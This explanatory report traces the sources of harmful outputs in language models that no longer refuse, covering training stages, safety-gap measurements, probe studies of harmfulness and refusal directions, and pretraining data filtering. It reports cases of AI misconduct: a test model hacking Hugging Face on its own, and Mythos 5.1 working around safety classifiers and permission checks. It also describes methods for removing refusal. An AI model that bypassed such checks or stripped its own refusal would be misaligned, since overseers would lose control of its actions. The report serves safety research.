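# Sources of harmful outputs in language models that no longer refuse

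## How a deployed model is trained and what refusal is

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Companies offer such models to the public as chatbots and as agents that operate software, and they train them to refuse certain requests, such as a request for help with a weapon or a fraud. Some models never fully learn to refuse, or later stop refusing. When such a model produces something harmful, the source may be the text from which it first learned language, the later training that was supposed to make it safe, a change that somebody made afterwards, or the words of the prompt. Telling these sources apart takes some knowledge of how developers build a model, because each step can add a behavior or suppress one.

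### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the effort. The developer gathers a huge body of text, mostly web pages, and trains the network to predict each next token by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The result is a base model, which *Controllable AI* (2026) describes as "fluent and broadly knowledgeable, but not yet adapted to any particular task". The model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, including dangerous facts, and also picks up the manners of the people and characters in the text. Developers can also exclude material from the training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions filtering this data, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists the composition of the pretraining data among its alignment improvements.

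Many developers then add a stage called midtraining, a term with no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and the later stages that turn the model into an assistant, in which more specialised data (code, mathematics, text formatted as instructions and answers) is mixed with general data. Midtraining can add skills. It also makes the distinction between a base model and an assistant less clear, because a midtrained base model has already been trained on examples of an assistant at work.

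Supervised fine-tuning turns the base model into an assistant. The model still predicts the next token, but the text is now curated dialogues in which, as *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) explains, a user asks something and an assistant answers well. *Controllable AI* holds that this stage elicits and formats abilities more than it teaches new ones. The model learns to refuse harmful requests if the assistant in the dialogues refuses them, but it would learn to give bad answers just as effectively if the dialogues contained those instead.

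In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several outputs for the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings so that it can score new responses. The language model then writes its own responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, commonly PPO according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. In symbols, training looks for the parameters that maximise E[R(x)], the average reward R over texts x that the model produces. If raters prefer a polite refusal to a recipe for poison, refusals become more likely and such recipes less likely. But the scores apply only to the text, and nobody checks the model's internal states, as *Who Put the I in AI?* points out. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*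 (2026) acknowledges that a model can therefore give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a reward model. The developer collects pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one not, and trains the language model to make the preferred response more likely relative to the other. DPO can suppress or encourage the same behaviours as RLHF, depending on what the pairs contrast. Either a person or another model can supply the preferences.

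Reinforcement learning can also use a program to check the model's answers, for instance by running code against tests. This builds skill, but it discourages harm only if harm affects the reward. In practice, developers repeat the training stages. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was trained: fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning again on the best of the model's own outputs, then more reinforcement learning. A habit learned in one round can therefore appear in the training data for the next.

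How much of all this concerns safety? Most companies do not publish the proportions. The Allen Institute for AI does, for a family of models that Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released with all its data and intermediate versions. Pretraining ran to as many as 5.9 trillion tokens and midtraining to another 100 billion. For the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, building the base took about 47 days and everything after it about nine. The smaller reasoning model, with 7 billion parameters, went through these later stages:

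| Stage | Training prompts | Safety prompts | Safety score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2,268,468 | 89,642 (4%) | 65.8 |
| DPO | 200,000 | 11,881 (6%) | 67.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 104,869 | no such category | 70.7 |

That is a small share, and other models wrote much of it. DeepSeek R1 wrote the fine-tuning answers to the safety prompts. In the DPO pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the preferred response and a much smaller Qwen model wrote the rejected one. So some of Olmo's refusal behavior probably comes from other companies' models. The score also kept rising during reinforcement learning, which had no dedicated safety prompts. These figures don't show why, because each stage changed many things at once.

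After training, the company that runs a model can still influence its behavior with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed ahead of whatever the user types. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, ranks system messages above the instructions of outside developers, which rank above the user's. A system prompt can suppress harm or add to it. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on its chat site improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. However, the same model complied more often than other recent Claude models with system prompts that instructed it to assert falsehoods it judged to be minor. In June 2026, Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts than its predecessor.

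Filters outside the model can also block requests. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical parameters but different safeguards. A blocked request may therefore be no evidence of what the model itself would have done.

### What counts as refusal

Refusal is when a model declines to do what a request asks. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) distinguishes safety-based refusal, where the model treats the request as harmful or disallowed, from evidence-based refusal, where an image does not show enough to answer the question. This report covers only safety-based refusal, which is also how *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) defines the term. A model that has lost safety-based refusal may still say that a photograph is too blurred to read.

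A model's stated refusal or agreement is a poor guide to whether it carries out a request. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 200 harmful prompts and classified each response only by whether it carried out the request. By that standard, the models complied 21% of the time, 17% in full and 4% in part. In another 2% of cases, an outside safety filter blocked the request, which is not a refusal by the model. The 21% is an average across models of very different ages, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.3, so it should not be read as the rate for any particular model.

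A model can sound as if it is refusing and still supply the harmful content. In a pilot published in July 2026, counter-terrorism researchers graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. The models refused outright in 57% of cases, and in 15% they gave a warning and then supplied the content. An evaluator who searched only for apologetic phrases would count the responses with warnings as refusals and understate the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers as asked.

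Instead of refusing outright, OpenAI's models may give a "safe completion", in which they help with what they safely can and leave out the dangerous part. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more readily when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk.

A model can come to lack refusal in several ways. Its developer may never have trained it in for the situation at hand. OpenAI says as much about its own models: real use throws up a long tail of odd contexts, and no training process covers them all. Ordinary fine-tuning can also wear refusal away, even when the person doing it wants nothing more than a better assistant for some harmless job. And someone can remove it on purpose from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody may download and alter. (A jailbreak, a prompt worded to get past refusal, is a different matter, since the model keeps its refusal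 and will use it on the next request.)

A model that never learned to refuse in some situation may still refuse normally in all others. If a model learned to refuse and later lost that behavior, it keeps any other changes from its safety training, unless the alteration that removed its refusals damaged those too. A model that doesn't refuse is therefore not necessarily equivalent to a base model that has only been trained to hold a polite conversation.

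Laboratories keep non-refusing models of their own to measure abilities that a refusal would hide. Anthropic's *System Card* mentions a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which exists during training, and says that outside evaluators may test a model with harmlessness training, without it, or both. In July 2026 Anthropic reported a test of whether Claude Opus 5 could run a political influence campaign. The fully trained model refused, which left open whether it could have done the work. The helpful-only version was well below the capability needed to run such a campaign by itself. Such comparisons measure what researchers call the safety gap, the difference in usable dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them.

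### Harm on request and harm nobody asked for

"Harmful output" refers to two quite different things. A model may give a user dangerous instructions that the user asked for, or it may threaten, deceive or sabotage when the user didn't want it to.

The *Model Spec* separates harm caused by following instructions from harm caused by pursuing the wrong objective. The first category, "harmful instructions", includes advice that helps a user carry out a violent act. The second, "misaligned goals", includes an assistant deleting all the files when the user asks it to clean up the desktop. Plain errors, such as a wrong medication dose, are a third category, and refusal has little to do with them.

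In a more dramatic case in July 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download. The model did so on its own, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). Unrequested harm can occur without anything like malice. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish the user's task. The company saw no sign of a separate goal.

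The two kinds of harm have different requirements. To give dangerous instructions on request, a model must have the relevant knowledge or be able to work it out, and it must be willing to answer. Refusal can directly block this kind of harm. Unrequested harm requires a disposition, meaning a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, and may require no specialist knowledge. Refusal offers much less protection against it because the request is innocent and the model has no reason to decline. An experiment that traces bomb-making instructions to their origin may therefore provide very little evidence about where threats and sabotage come from.

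### What counts as a source

An ingredient is a source of a harmful output if changing that ingredient alone changes how often the output appears. Testing this means counting how often the output appears with two models, or two prompts, that differ only in that ingredient.

In the counter-terrorism pilot, researchers kept the technical content of each request the same and changed only the stated reason for asking. When the reason changed from an openly harmful purpose to research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. The wording of the prompt was thus a source of harmful answers from these models, though the models must already have had the knowledge in those answers.

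It is hard to isolate the effect of one dataset, because adding it also means more training. While choosing the data for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a fixed mix of 100,000 examples, then trained other models on the same mix plus up to 100,000 examples from one other dataset. All five of the datasets they added raised the score on a test of instruction-following. A dataset of precise instructions raised it from 35.7 to 70.4, and even the safety data raised it to 40.9. Some of the improvement may come from the extra training. A stricter comparison would add an equal quantity of neutral text to the fixed mix. The same concern applies to any claim that a particular dataset made a model harmful.

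Several sources can also be necessary at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without refusal gives usable dangerous instructions in 90 of 100 attempts. If its refusal is restored, the figure falls to 2. If refusal stays off but the model is retrained from the start without the dangerous documents, the figure falls to 5. The loss of refusal then accounts for 88 of the 90 answers and the documents for 85, a total of 173. The two counts overlap because a dangerous answer requires both knowledge and willingness, and removing either one prevents most of the answers. The blame therefore can't be divided into shares that add up to 100%.

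The result also depends on which version of the model the experimenter starts with. If the model still refuses, removing the documents could lower the count by at most 2, and someone who tested only that version might conclude that pretraining data hardly mattered. Factorial experiments guard against this mistake by testing every combination of ingredients.

How to deal with a harmful model depends on the source of the harm, because the remedies differ and so do the people who can apply them. The original developer can filter dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data. That filter would not remove hostility added by later fine-tuning, but whoever ran the fine-tuning or hosts the resulting model is in a position to catch it. A company can monitor its own service for malicious prompts, but it can't monitor models running on other people's computers.

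Developers of open-weight models have to make this choice before release, because nobody can recall a file that others have already downloaded. The counter-terrorism pilot included two open-weight models whose safeguards other people had deliberately removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Those figures measure how often the models complied, not whether their answers were correct. A model that complies but gets the chemistry wrong calls for a different response from one that gets it right. To find out which kind it has, a developer can remove the model's refusal and test what remains, but it has to do this before release too.

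## What refusal holds back and what its loss leaves in place

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested ten open-weight models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, both as released and with refusal removed. Removing refusal left the models' knowledge about the same, but they answered many more dangerous questions.

### Estimating the safety gap

The researchers wanted to know how often a model gives accurate, usable instructions in response to a dangerous request. The direct way would be to ask realistic dangerous questions and compare the responses with answers from experts. They knew of no such set of questions, and publishing one would be a risk in itself. So they measured knowledge and willingness separately and multiplied the two:

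capability = accuracy on a knowledge test × compliance rate

The safety gap is then the difference between a model's scores with and without refusal.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test with nearly 4,000 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge that is useful for weapons or attacks, but most are harmless in themselves. To keep refusal from affecting the score, the researchers took the most probable of the letters A, B, C and D as the answer, even if the model was more likely to refuse. They measured compliance with 1,111 openly harmful questions written by a language model, and a second model judged whether each response complied.

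Accuracy on the biology questions rose with model size, from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to about 85% for the 405-billion-parameter one. Removing refusal hardly changed these figures, but it raised compliance with harmful questions from below 5% for most of the released models to as much as 95%.

A hypothetical model with an accuracy of 0.80 that complies with 4% of harmful requests has an estimated capability of 0.80 × 0.04 = 0.032. If it loses its refusal and complies with 95%, the estimate rises to 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, almost 24 times as high, although the model has learned nothing new.

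The gap in scores between the released models and those with refusal removed widened with model size. Nearly all the released Llama models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, so anyone who tested only those might have concluded that larger models were no more dangerous. With refusal removed, scores rose with size because the larger models contained more knowledge. Qwen 2.5 showed the same pattern.

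Llama-3.3-70B was an exception. Even as released, it complied with far more harmful questions than its relatives, so its score was higher before refusal removal and it had less refusal to remove. The largest model's result is not strictly comparable with the others because the model was too big for the researchers' standard procedure and they used a compressed copy instead.

These are old models by now. The best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), which cites the UK's AI Security Institute. Accuracy, one half of the formula, has probably risen a good deal since Llama 3.

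### Problems with the formula

The formula counts correct guesses as capability. WMDP questions have four options, so a model with no dangerous knowledge still gets about 25% of them right. If that model complies with 95% of requests, its estimated capability is 0.25 × 0.95, or about 0.24, when it should be near zero.

Accuracy on four-choice questions can easily be corrected for guessing. Suppose a model answers a share k of the questions correctly without guessing and picks at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then a = k + (1 − k)/4, which rearranges to k = (a − 0.25)/0.75. For the hypothetical model with an accuracy of 0.80, k is about 0.73, so the estimate of its capability without refusal falls from 0.76 to about 0.70.

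The correction matters more for small models. An accuracy of 55% becomes 0.40, and one of 85% becomes 0.80. The largest Llama therefore has about twice as much of the tested knowledge as the smallest, whereas the raw scores suggest only about half as much again. At equal compliance, the gap widens with size more steeply than the uncorrected figures imply. (Even the corrected figures are rough, because a model that can rule out two wrong options will guess right half the time.)

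Multiplying also assumes that a model would do equally well on the questions it answers and the ones it refuses. Suppose a model could give good answers to 50 of 100 dangerous questions if it never refused, but it complies with only 50 requests. The formula predicts 25 good answers, but the true number could be anywhere from 0, if the model refuses exactly the questions it could have answered well, to 50, if it refuses exactly the others. A model that could answer 80 of the questions well and complies with 95 requests must give between 75 and 80 good answers, and the formula predicts 76. So the estimate is most trustworthy for models without refusal and least trustworthy for those that refuse about half the time.

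Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this assumption in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*. They removed the answer options from the WMDP questions and asked two 8-billion-parameter models the open versions, running each question ten times on a Llama model and eight times on a Qwen model. On the multiple-choice versions, the models answered the questions they had often refused in open form correctly about as often as the ones they had never refused. Knowledge and refusal seem to be roughly independent in these two models, so multiplication is a fair approximation.

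The same experiment shows why a WMDP score does not measure safety training. The models almost never refused a multiple-choice question, even when they usually refused the open-ended version. A high score shows that a model has the knowledge, but not whether it would share it in response to an open-ended question.

No simple correction accounts for the difference between picking the right option out of four and writing instructions that work. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate will be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the mostly harmless ones in WMDP. Stricter grading helps with the compliance half. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models on 542 biology prompts and had three grading models vote on whether each response contained the specific substance of what the user asked for, so vague or evasive responses didn't count. This still measures access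 to information, not whether anyone could use it.

### Tests of gpt-oss and GLM-5.2

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it did something closer to the direct test to find out the worst that someone could do with the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that refused close to 0% of unsafe requests, with no loss of general ability, and other versions trained to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

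One biology test requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts score about 20%. The released gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused, while a version with extra biology training scored higher than the experts.

The zero therefore didn't measure what the model could do. But the later score doesn't isolate the effect of refusal either, because that version had also been trained on biology questions and to use a web browser better. Wallace and colleagues attribute the improvement across their biology tests partly to lost refusal and partly to greater ability. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with a version that no longer refused but had neither the extra training nor the browser.

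Most of the other biology tests consisted of questions about ordinary laboratory work. The released model rarely refused those questions, so its scores already reflected its ability. Even after the additional training, the model was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

In cybersecurity, gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's test tasks, so removing its refusal could not add anything. Specialised training raised its scores on professional-level hacking puzzles slightly, but within the margin of error, and no version could break into any of the simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches too early, rather than from the hacking itself.

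OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded from these tests that even the specially trained versions did not reach "High" capability in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI defines "High" as the level at which a model could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. The group's conclusion applies to one model from 2025.

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI (2026), a US government centre that tests AI models, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI also found that its safeguards allow it to help develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that in tests by the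 nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark with it.

On hacking tasks like these, both gpt-oss and GLM-5.2 have a safety gap close to zero because neither refused much in the first place. Yet gpt-oss was bad at hacking, while GLM-5.2 is good at it. A small gap is reassuring only if the capability is low, so an evaluator needs to publish both scores and not just the difference between them.

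Safety also depends more on refusal in open-weight models than in closed ones, because refusal is among the few safeguards that remain once the weights are public, as UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out. A model without the dangerous knowledge would have less to reveal, but deleting knowledge after training is difficult. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes tests of several deletion methods on harmless stand-ins for dangerous skills. None of the methods both withstood later tampering and left other abilities intact.

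### Recognising harm and refusing it

The safety gap shows that knowledge survives the loss of refusal, but not what else survives. Suppose a model that used to refuse requests for help with fraud now grants them. It may no longer distinguish fraud from ordinary business, or it may still do so internally and answer anyway. The compliance rate would be the same either way, but the repair would differ. The model would have to relearn the distinction in the first case, but only start acting on it again in the second.

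To tell these apart, researchers look at the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for every token. They can train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from these numbers whether a request is harmful.

In a chat model's input, the user's last word is followed by a few formatting tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last formatting token, just before the answer. At the end of the request, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. Just before the answer, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or comply, so the activations for a harmful request that the model was about to fulfil resembled those for a harmless one.

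The researchers also tried to show that the two signals have different functions. They took harmless requests, added a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, and had the model answer "No" or "Certainly". Shifting the activations in the direction associated with harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting them in the direction associated with refusal generally left it at "No".

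But a reader of the LessWrong post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* pointed out that "No" is also a word of refusal, and the researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by prompting such words. The flip to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness signal is distinct from refusal. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence, since it could mean either that the model's judgement was intact or that the shift simply made "No" more likely.

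Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that this barely changed the internal signal of harmfulness. Because that training was deliberately harmful, the result doesn't show what happens when someone fine-tunes a model on harmless data and accidentally weakens its refusal.

### A probe applied to 138 fine-tuned models

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight chat models from five families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on ordinary datasets such as general instructions, programming tasks, school mathematics and medical exam questions. This produced 138 new models. They counted refusal as weakened in the 84 models whose compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points, and as kept in the other 54.

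For each original model, researchers trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then froze the probes and applied them to the fine-tuned versions. Freezing the probes makes the test much stricter, because they work only if the information about harmfulness is still in the same place and form. A new probe trained on each fine-tuned model could find that information even if it had moved.

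The main measure is how far apart the probe's scores are for the two kinds of request. The researchers divided the difference between the average scores by the typical spread within each group. They then divided the fine-tuned model's separation by the original's. With invented numbers, if the groups were 5 spreads apart in the original model and 1.9 in the fine-tuned one, the fine-tuned model would have kept 1.9/5 = 0.38 of the separation.

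At the end of the request, all 138 models kept between 0.97 and 1.13 of the original separation, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But just before the answer, the median share retained was 0.87 in models that had kept refusal and 0.38 in models with weakened refusal.

Scores for harmful requests moved toward the harmless range, while scores for harmless requests stayed the same. With the cut-off that had worked for the original model, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in models with weakened refusal when applied just before the answer, compared with at most 3% when applied at the end of the request.

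Models whose harmful compliance had risen more kept less separation just before the answer. The rank correlation across all 138 models was −0.87, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orderings. Separation at the end of the request showed no such relation (0.16).

The same pattern appeared in individual requests. On a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones, the harmful requests that the fine-tuned models fulfilled had a median of 0.39 just before the answer, compared with 0.62 for those they refused. At the end of the request, the fulfilled ones were still at 0.95. So these models still represented the requests as harmful at that point, and the signal weakened over the next few tokens.

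Cao and colleagues also checked whether their result depended on their choice of probe or requests. Each figure below is the median share of the original separation that remained.

| Measurement | End of request, refusal weakened | End of request, refusal kept | Before answer, refusal weakened | Before answer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| New probe for each model | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
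| Frozen probe, requests from other collections | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Frozen probe for request length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

A new probe recovered some but not all of the separation before the answer, so fine-tuning had partly rearranged the information and partly reduced it. The probe for request length, which is unrelated to harm, also lost separation there, so fine-tuning disturbs this position in general. But separation for harmfulness followed the change in refusal much more closely than separation for length did.

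In the third row, which covers requests from collections the probe had never seen, the separation at the end of the request fell to 0.84 in models with weakened refusal, and the probe was already less accurate in the original models. So "intact" is too strong a word for these requests, although the contrast between the two positions remains.

The measure also can't replace a compliance rate. Qwen3-32B kept at least 0.57 of the separation even when its refusal had clearly weakened, while some versions of Gemma with almost unchanged refusal kept less than that. Researchers can use the probe to rank fine-tuned versions of one model, but not to compare models from different families. The researchers didn't test fine-tuning by reinforcement learning or models with more than 32 billion parameters.

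### What "decodable" does not prove

A probe can sometimes read harmfulness from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that information. The clearest example is Codestral-Mamba, a coding model that had only light safety training and rarely refuses. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a probe can separate harmful from harmless requests in this model almost perfectly, but that amplifying the model's internal signal for refusal never made it refuse and produced gibberish at high settings. The model had apparently never learned to do much with its information about harm.

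A probe may also detect something simpler than harm. Harmful and harmless requests in a benchmark often come from different collections, so they differ in vocabulary and style. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* warns that near-perfect scores can mislead for this reason, since a probe can rely on superficial wording. Cao and colleagues controlled for length by comparing requests with the same number of words, and their result held. They could not rule out every difference in style, and the weaker scores on unfamiliar collections suggest that part of the original probe's success came from such differences.

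The correlation of −0.87 does not establish causation either. The change just before the answer might make the model comply, or the change and the compliance might both result from some other effect of fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues do not determine which.

For tracing harmful outputs to their source, it also matters when a model acquires the distinction. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 base models with the versions that their developers had turned into assistants. Probes could already read harmfulness in the base models, before any safety training, and the later training did not systematically make it easier to read. What the later training did strengthen, in all 18 pairs, was the internal push toward refusal when a request was harmful. Recognition of harm thus appears to come mostly from pretraining, while safety training connects it to refusal.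 (The inputs to the base models and the assistants were not quite the same, but the push toward refusal also grew in the six pairs that the researchers tested on identical inputs.)

In six models that reason before they reply, Weng and colleagues could detect harmfulness throughout the reasoning, but the push toward refusal stayed weak until just before the visible answer, when it jumped. These results also fit with the change that Cao and colleagues found just before the answer.

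However, a model that is likely to open with a refusal can still go on to produce harmful content. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on harmful examples. The models then complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests in a cybersecurity test, although probes could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones very well. Each model had a newly trained probe, so this result shows that the information was still present somewhere in the model, but not that it kept its old form. Another test used 68 requests for which one fine-tuned model was 60% to 90% likely to open with a refusal. In 52 of these cases, the response still went on to harmful content.

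Some evidence comes from asking the model directly, without probes. *GrandGuard* (2026) asked chatbots to classify prompts that could be risky for elderly users as safe or unsafe. Most models flagged at least 60% of the prompts as unsafe. When the same models responded to the prompts, the share of safe responses ranged from 22.6% to 89.8%, and for some models it was up to 50 percentage points below the share of prompts they had flagged.

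None of those models had undergone refusal removal, so a gap between judgement and behaviour can exist in a model as its developer released it. Finding a gap in a fine-tuned model therefore does not prove that the fine-tuning created it. Establishing that requires comparing the model before and after fine-tuning, as Cao and colleagues did.

### One internal direction or several

If recognition and refusal are separate, how much of the model does refusal itself involve? According to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), refusal of harmful requests depends on one small internal component. This would explain why a model can lose refusal and keep nearly everything else, including its score on WMDP. (Removal can have side effects, which depend on how somebody does it.)

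Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) have since disputed that picture in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They looked at 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests with missing details and of tasks that a chatbot cannot perform. For each category they found a separate direction, meaning a particular pattern of change in the activations. On a scale where 1 means that two directions are identical and 0 that they are unrelated, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest.

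Yet when the researchers amplified these directions one at a time, each had almost the same effect, making the model refuse more and more requests, harmful and harmless alike. The manner of refusal differed, and the model might cite a policy, ask for missing details or politely change the subject. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions affect how a model refuses much more than whether it does.

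In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) asked how many directions are needed to control refusal reliably. For refusal that comes from safety training, one was enough, and adding more made little difference. Different methods of analysis produced different directions that worked about equally well, so one direction may be sufficient without being the only one. This is compatible with earlier work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who identified several independent directions for refusal.

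Wang and colleagues found, however, that even five directions together did not fully capture refusals unrelated to safety, such as declining to explain nuclear fusion because the instructions say to refuse everything. The study covered only two fairly small models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, so the exact numbers may not carry over to larger models.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. A complicated mechanism can have a simple control, and the evidence so far is compatible with refusal working that way. The evidence does rule out the idea that all refusal is one thing. When Joad and colleagues suppressed the direction for safety refusals, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, but they still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities.

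A model that has lost its refusal behavior may still decline a dangerous request, either because it lacks the knowledge or because the question is too vague to answer. A tester who treats every such refusal as ignorance will underestimate what the model knows. Multiple-choice accuracy avoids this mistake because it counts the most likely answer letter, however likely a refusal is, but it doesn't measure whether the model could write out the answer in full.

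## Harmful knowledge learned in pretraining

When a model that doesn't refuse gives correct technical instructions for something dangerous, it most likely learned the facts from its pretraining text. During training, a model predicts a virology paper better if it has stored some virology. Even small amounts of text on a subject can be enough. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from English web pages that occasionally quoted French phrases.

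The facts in a harmful output could come from pretraining, fine-tuning, the prompt or the model's own reasoning. To test whether they come from pretraining, a researcher can train one model on all the pretraining text and another on the same text with the dangerous documents removed, then compare the two when neither refuses. This comparison uses data filtering, which people usually discuss as a safeguard, as an ablation.

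Few groups have run this experiment, because it requires training at least two models from scratch. Stella Biderman of the nonprofit research group EleutherAI told Fortune (2025) that most academic and nonprofit groups can't afford such work, and that the companies with the resources are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. OpenAI has disclosed that it filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data, especially to remove hazardous biosecurity knowledge. But O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) noted in *Deep Ignorance* that none of the developers that mentioned such filtering had given precise details of what they removed or how they measured the effect.

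### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered its data

O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford trained a family of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data with extra science and instruction-like material. The models had the same architecture and training settings and differed only in their training documents. Filtering left less text, so the filtered models repeated a little of theirs to reach 550 billion tokens. None of the models had assistant training, so refusals didn't hide what they knew.

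The target was biology relevant to weapons, measured by the biology questions in WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Dombrowski and colleagues also used.

In the first filtering stage, a program searched about 410 million web documents for 6,178 blocklisted technical terms and flagged any document containing at least two of them, which left 91.58% of the documents unflagged. A language model had extracted the terms from 15,231 papers that WMDP's makers had labelled as on target. In the second stage, a small classifier scored how likely each flagged document was to be on target.

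The "strong" filter did not use the classifier and removed everything flagged, which came to 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. The "weak" filter did the same in pretraining but used the classifier in midtraining, where it removed 4.96% of documents. Even with the classifier in both stages, filtering added only 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

The blocklist removed a lot of harmless text. On a labelled test set that included web pages, it caught 98% of the target documents, but 56% of what it flagged was off target. That share was probably higher in the real corpus, where target documents are rarer. When set to remove only documents with a predicted probability above 50% of being on target, the classifier removed 0.94% of pretraining documents, about a ninth of what the blocklist had flagged.

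### Scores against chance

O'Brien and colleagues tested the biology knowledge in two ways. In the multiple-choice version, the prompt lists four answers and the model picks one. In the "cloze" version, the researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, without listing the options together, and count the most probable as its choice. Guessing scores 25% on both.

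| Filter in pretraining | Filter in midtraining | Multiple choice | Cloze | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist (strong) | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist (weak) | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
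| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

Every filtered model scored close to chance on the cloze test but 9 to 12 points above chance on multiple choice, which is roughly half or more of the unfiltered model's lead over chance.

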